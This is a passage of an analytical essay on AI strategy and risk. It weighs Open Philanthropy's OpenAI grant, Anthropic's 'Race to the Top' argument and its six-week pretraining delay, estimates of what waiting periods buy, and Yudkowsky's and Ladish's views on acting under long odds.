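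The grant was a bet on influence, so a failure could do more than waste the money. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman made this objection within weeks. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, and Hoffman thought it was a bad sign that a board seat cost only $30 million. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, he reasoned, it was getting something else from the deal, most likely the endorsement of people who worried about AI risk.

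Hoffman's premise turned out to be partly wrong. OpenAI later reported that its nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly a quarter of the total. The grant was therefore more important than he assumed, and anyone who thinks OpenAI started a dangerous race should count this against it. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more afterwards, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI's later growth depended on the earlier $30 million.

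Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out when the employees and Microsoft opposed it. This is fairly strong evidence that a board seat was worth less than it appeared in 2017, though outsiders can't see what Karnofsky achieved in four years of quieter oversight.

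Calling the grant a mistake just because OpenAI became a leader in a race would be outcome bias. But Hoffman's objection was available at the time, and it concerned a downside that a funder misses by counting only successes and failures. A funder that lends its reputation to a laboratory makes it easier for the laboratory to recruit people who care about safety, which may be good or bad depending on what the laboratory does next.

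### Altman and Bankman-Fried

Nate Silver has compared Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, and Rob Wiblin asked him in their 2024 interview whether the two cases were structurally similar. The resemblance is clear enough. Altman had told Silver that AI was worth the risk of catastrophe, and most of the people who would suffer in one had never agreed to the bet. (Whether a decision-maker should defer to their greater caution is a separate dispute, among philosophers.)

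The comparison is also uncomfortable because risk accumulates when a gamble is repeated. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten generations would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, even if each release looked like a good bet by itself. Risk accumulated in the same way in Bankman-Fried's hypothetical coin flips, but much faster.

But we can't conclude much about their conduct by comparing their attitudes to risk. Bankman-Fried secretly took deposits that customers could have withdrawn if they had known, whereas Altman has discussed the danger in public. Altman's willingness to take one enormous risk also doesn't show that he would keep playing double or nothing. And while customers would have kept their money if Bankman-Fried had refused to use it, other companies would probably have carried on building advanced AI if Altman had refused, so the relevant risk is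 the amount his participation adds. Everyone in a race can use that defence, including the people who started it, so it deserves some suspicion.

### Anthropic as a bet on a careful developer

Anthropic's founders turned that defence into a strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how developers behave, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says a company that builds AI carefully can make the whole industry safer, because other developers can copy its published safety methods and have to match its practices to hire the best people.

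He gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This is his own account, but some public evidence fits it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions Anthropic would take as its models grew more dangerous.

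Several of the company's first backers also funded AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Their money probably mattered much more to the company than buying its listed shares would today.

Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In 2022 the Amodeis said Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art without racing ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Anthropic could set an example from second place.

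RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives rough numbers for the company's side. If the future has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops the most powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would be a bad bet, even for someone who finds a 20% risk horrifying.

That comparison leaves out two things. Anthropic might take part and still not get there first, and its participation might change how its rivals behave. Let w be the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and let d be the number of percentage points by which competition from Anthropic lowers the chance of a good outcome when a rival does. Taking part is better than staying out if

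80w + (60 − d)(1 − w) > 60

If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning the race, it should take part only if d is below 10 points. Nobody has measured d. If Anthropic's example makes rivals safer, as Amodei believes, d is negative and the case for taking part is easy to make. If Mowshowitz is right, d is positive and perhaps large.

The answer also depends on how much the company trusts itself. Another commenter guessed that Amodei thinks the risk is below 1% if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first under his leadership. Replacing 80% with 99% raises the tolerable d from 10 points to almost 20. A founder who overrates their team by that much will therefore accept nearly twice as much damage from competition, another example of the unilateralist's curse.

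Critics doubt that Anthropic will keep its promises. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

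*'Not a safe AI company'*, by The Next Web's Ana Maria Constantin (2026), reports the Center's three more specific charges. The Center says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The dropped commitments matter most to the strategic argument. If other companies copied the original policy, they may also copy the weaker one. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders have less reason to rely on that now that the company has withdrawn an earlier promise about pausing. He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic does this, but only sometimes.

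The number and fame of the signatories are weaker evidence than the charges. The signatories include people who want to halt AI and others who want to build it as fast as possible, so they can't all agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also doesn't address whether the world would be safer if the company closed and its researchers joined its rivals. The same question applies to the company's defenders, many of whom stand to gain from its success. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies, and its donors' large holdings of Anthropic shares make that criticism harder to dismiss.

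### What a six-week delay buys

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights (the files that contain the trained system), and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to a September essay that called for slower AI development.

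The next day, Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It reported that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, had used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate is so small mainly because it assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can still run experiments, improve their training methods and use existing models to help them. When the big training run starts in January, six weeks of extra progress make up for nearly all the lost time. On these figures, a day's delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by one to two hours.

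Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow progress further if the company doesn't replace them. The possible results may also vary widely around the median.

More importantly, the model estimates when dangerous AI will arrive, while Amodei's stated reasons were mostly about what condition the company would be in when it did. If six weeks of work stopped a foreign government from stealing Anthropic's AI model, the delay could be very valuable even if it didn't postpone dangerous AI. If the security work would have happened anyway, the delay achieved little. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was presenting a natural gap as a sacrifice. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception.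 Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, because they don't know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay may do Anthropic a lot of commercial harm even though it gives the world hardly any extra time.

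Two or three days can still look valuable in an expected value calculation. Suppose an extra year before dangerous AI would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and every day of that year is equally useful. Then 2.5 days would remove 0.034 percentage points, or 3.4 basis points. At the $100 million to $1 billion per basis point suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum, that is worth between $340 million and $3.4 billion. This result depends mostly on the five-point figure, which is invented, and the calculation fails if safety research needs a long uninterrupted period to achieve anything.

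Amodei also proposed a waiting period for the whole industry. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimates below assume that companies keep to the waiting period for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | Source | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
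|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Lifland | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days | Lifland | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

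The results agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period slows research only a little because companies keep using their best previous model, which is slightly less advanced. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If delays grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months.

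Other critics think modest delays are inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Similarly, Silver told Wiblin that he thought the extreme pandemic policies of Sweden and New Zealand had worked better than the compromises in between, as in poker hands where a player should raise or fold but never call.

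Whether that applies to AI depends on how the benefits of extra time add up. If alignment takes ten years to solve and companies will build superintelligence in three, an extra four months achieves almost nothing. If safety improves steadily, four months is worth about a third of a year's progress. Lifland's group leans towards the first view. They think getting the risk very low would take many years, so they want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming as slowly as they safely can if the negotiations fail. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The models of waiting periods can't settle this because they estimate how much time a policy gains, not what people could do with it.

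### Long shots by people who expect to lose

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay proposing "Death with Dignity" as a strategy. He wrote that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI, but that people should keep trying to improve its chances because that would be more dignified than giving up. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance from 1% to 2% would add about as much dignity as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

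The essay is partly a warning against desperate gambles. Someone who expects everyone to die may feel they have nothing to lose and try a reckless or unethical scheme. Yudkowsky also objected to people who assume something convenient but unlikely because they see no hope otherwise. They seldom stop at one assumption. A plan that needs five independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of working. A person who assumes all five may then neglect ordinary work that would improve the odds by a tenth of a percentage point, which is about three times the plan's chance of success.

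Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied the same month that "play to your outs" was a better way to think about long odds than preparing to die well. In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing game. A player with four outs among 40 remaining cards has a 10% chance of drawing one next, but should play as if one will come, since losing slowly is no better than losing now.

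For a single decision with known odds, both slogans usually favor whatever makes survival most likely. They can differ over gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a bold plan is equally likely to raise it to 25% or lower it to 2%. The average is 13.5%, so someone playing to their outs should go ahead. Someone who chose by average log-odds would refuse, because the fall from 10% to 2% is larger in log-odds than the rise to 25%. If the numbers are right, refusing leaves the chance of survival 3.5 percentage points lower. Refusing makes sense only as protection against bad estimates, and a desperate person probably does overestimate a bold plan's chances.

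A more serious weakness of the card-game comparison is that a card player knows which cards would help and can't harm anyone outside the game by chasing them. A pessimist who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival might consider a drastic act that has a 2% chance of saving everyone but otherwise ruins every other route to safety. By the pessimist's estimate, the act doubles humanity's chance of survival. But if the true chance without the act is 20%, the act cuts it to 2%.

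Even a little doubt should stop the pessimist from acting. Someone who thinks the chance is either 1% or 20% should act only if they are at least 95% sure it is 1%, and few people's views about AI deserve that much confidence. The unilateralist's curse is a further reason for restraint, because the people most tempted by such acts are those with the highest p(doom), whether or not they are right.

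Most long shots, by contrast, leave everyone else's chances much as they were. A researcher might spend three years on an alignment idea with a 1% chance of working, or a diplomat might work on a treaty that will probably never be signed. Ladish's advice suits them well, while Yudkowsky's warning applies to people whose plans would use up other people's chances.
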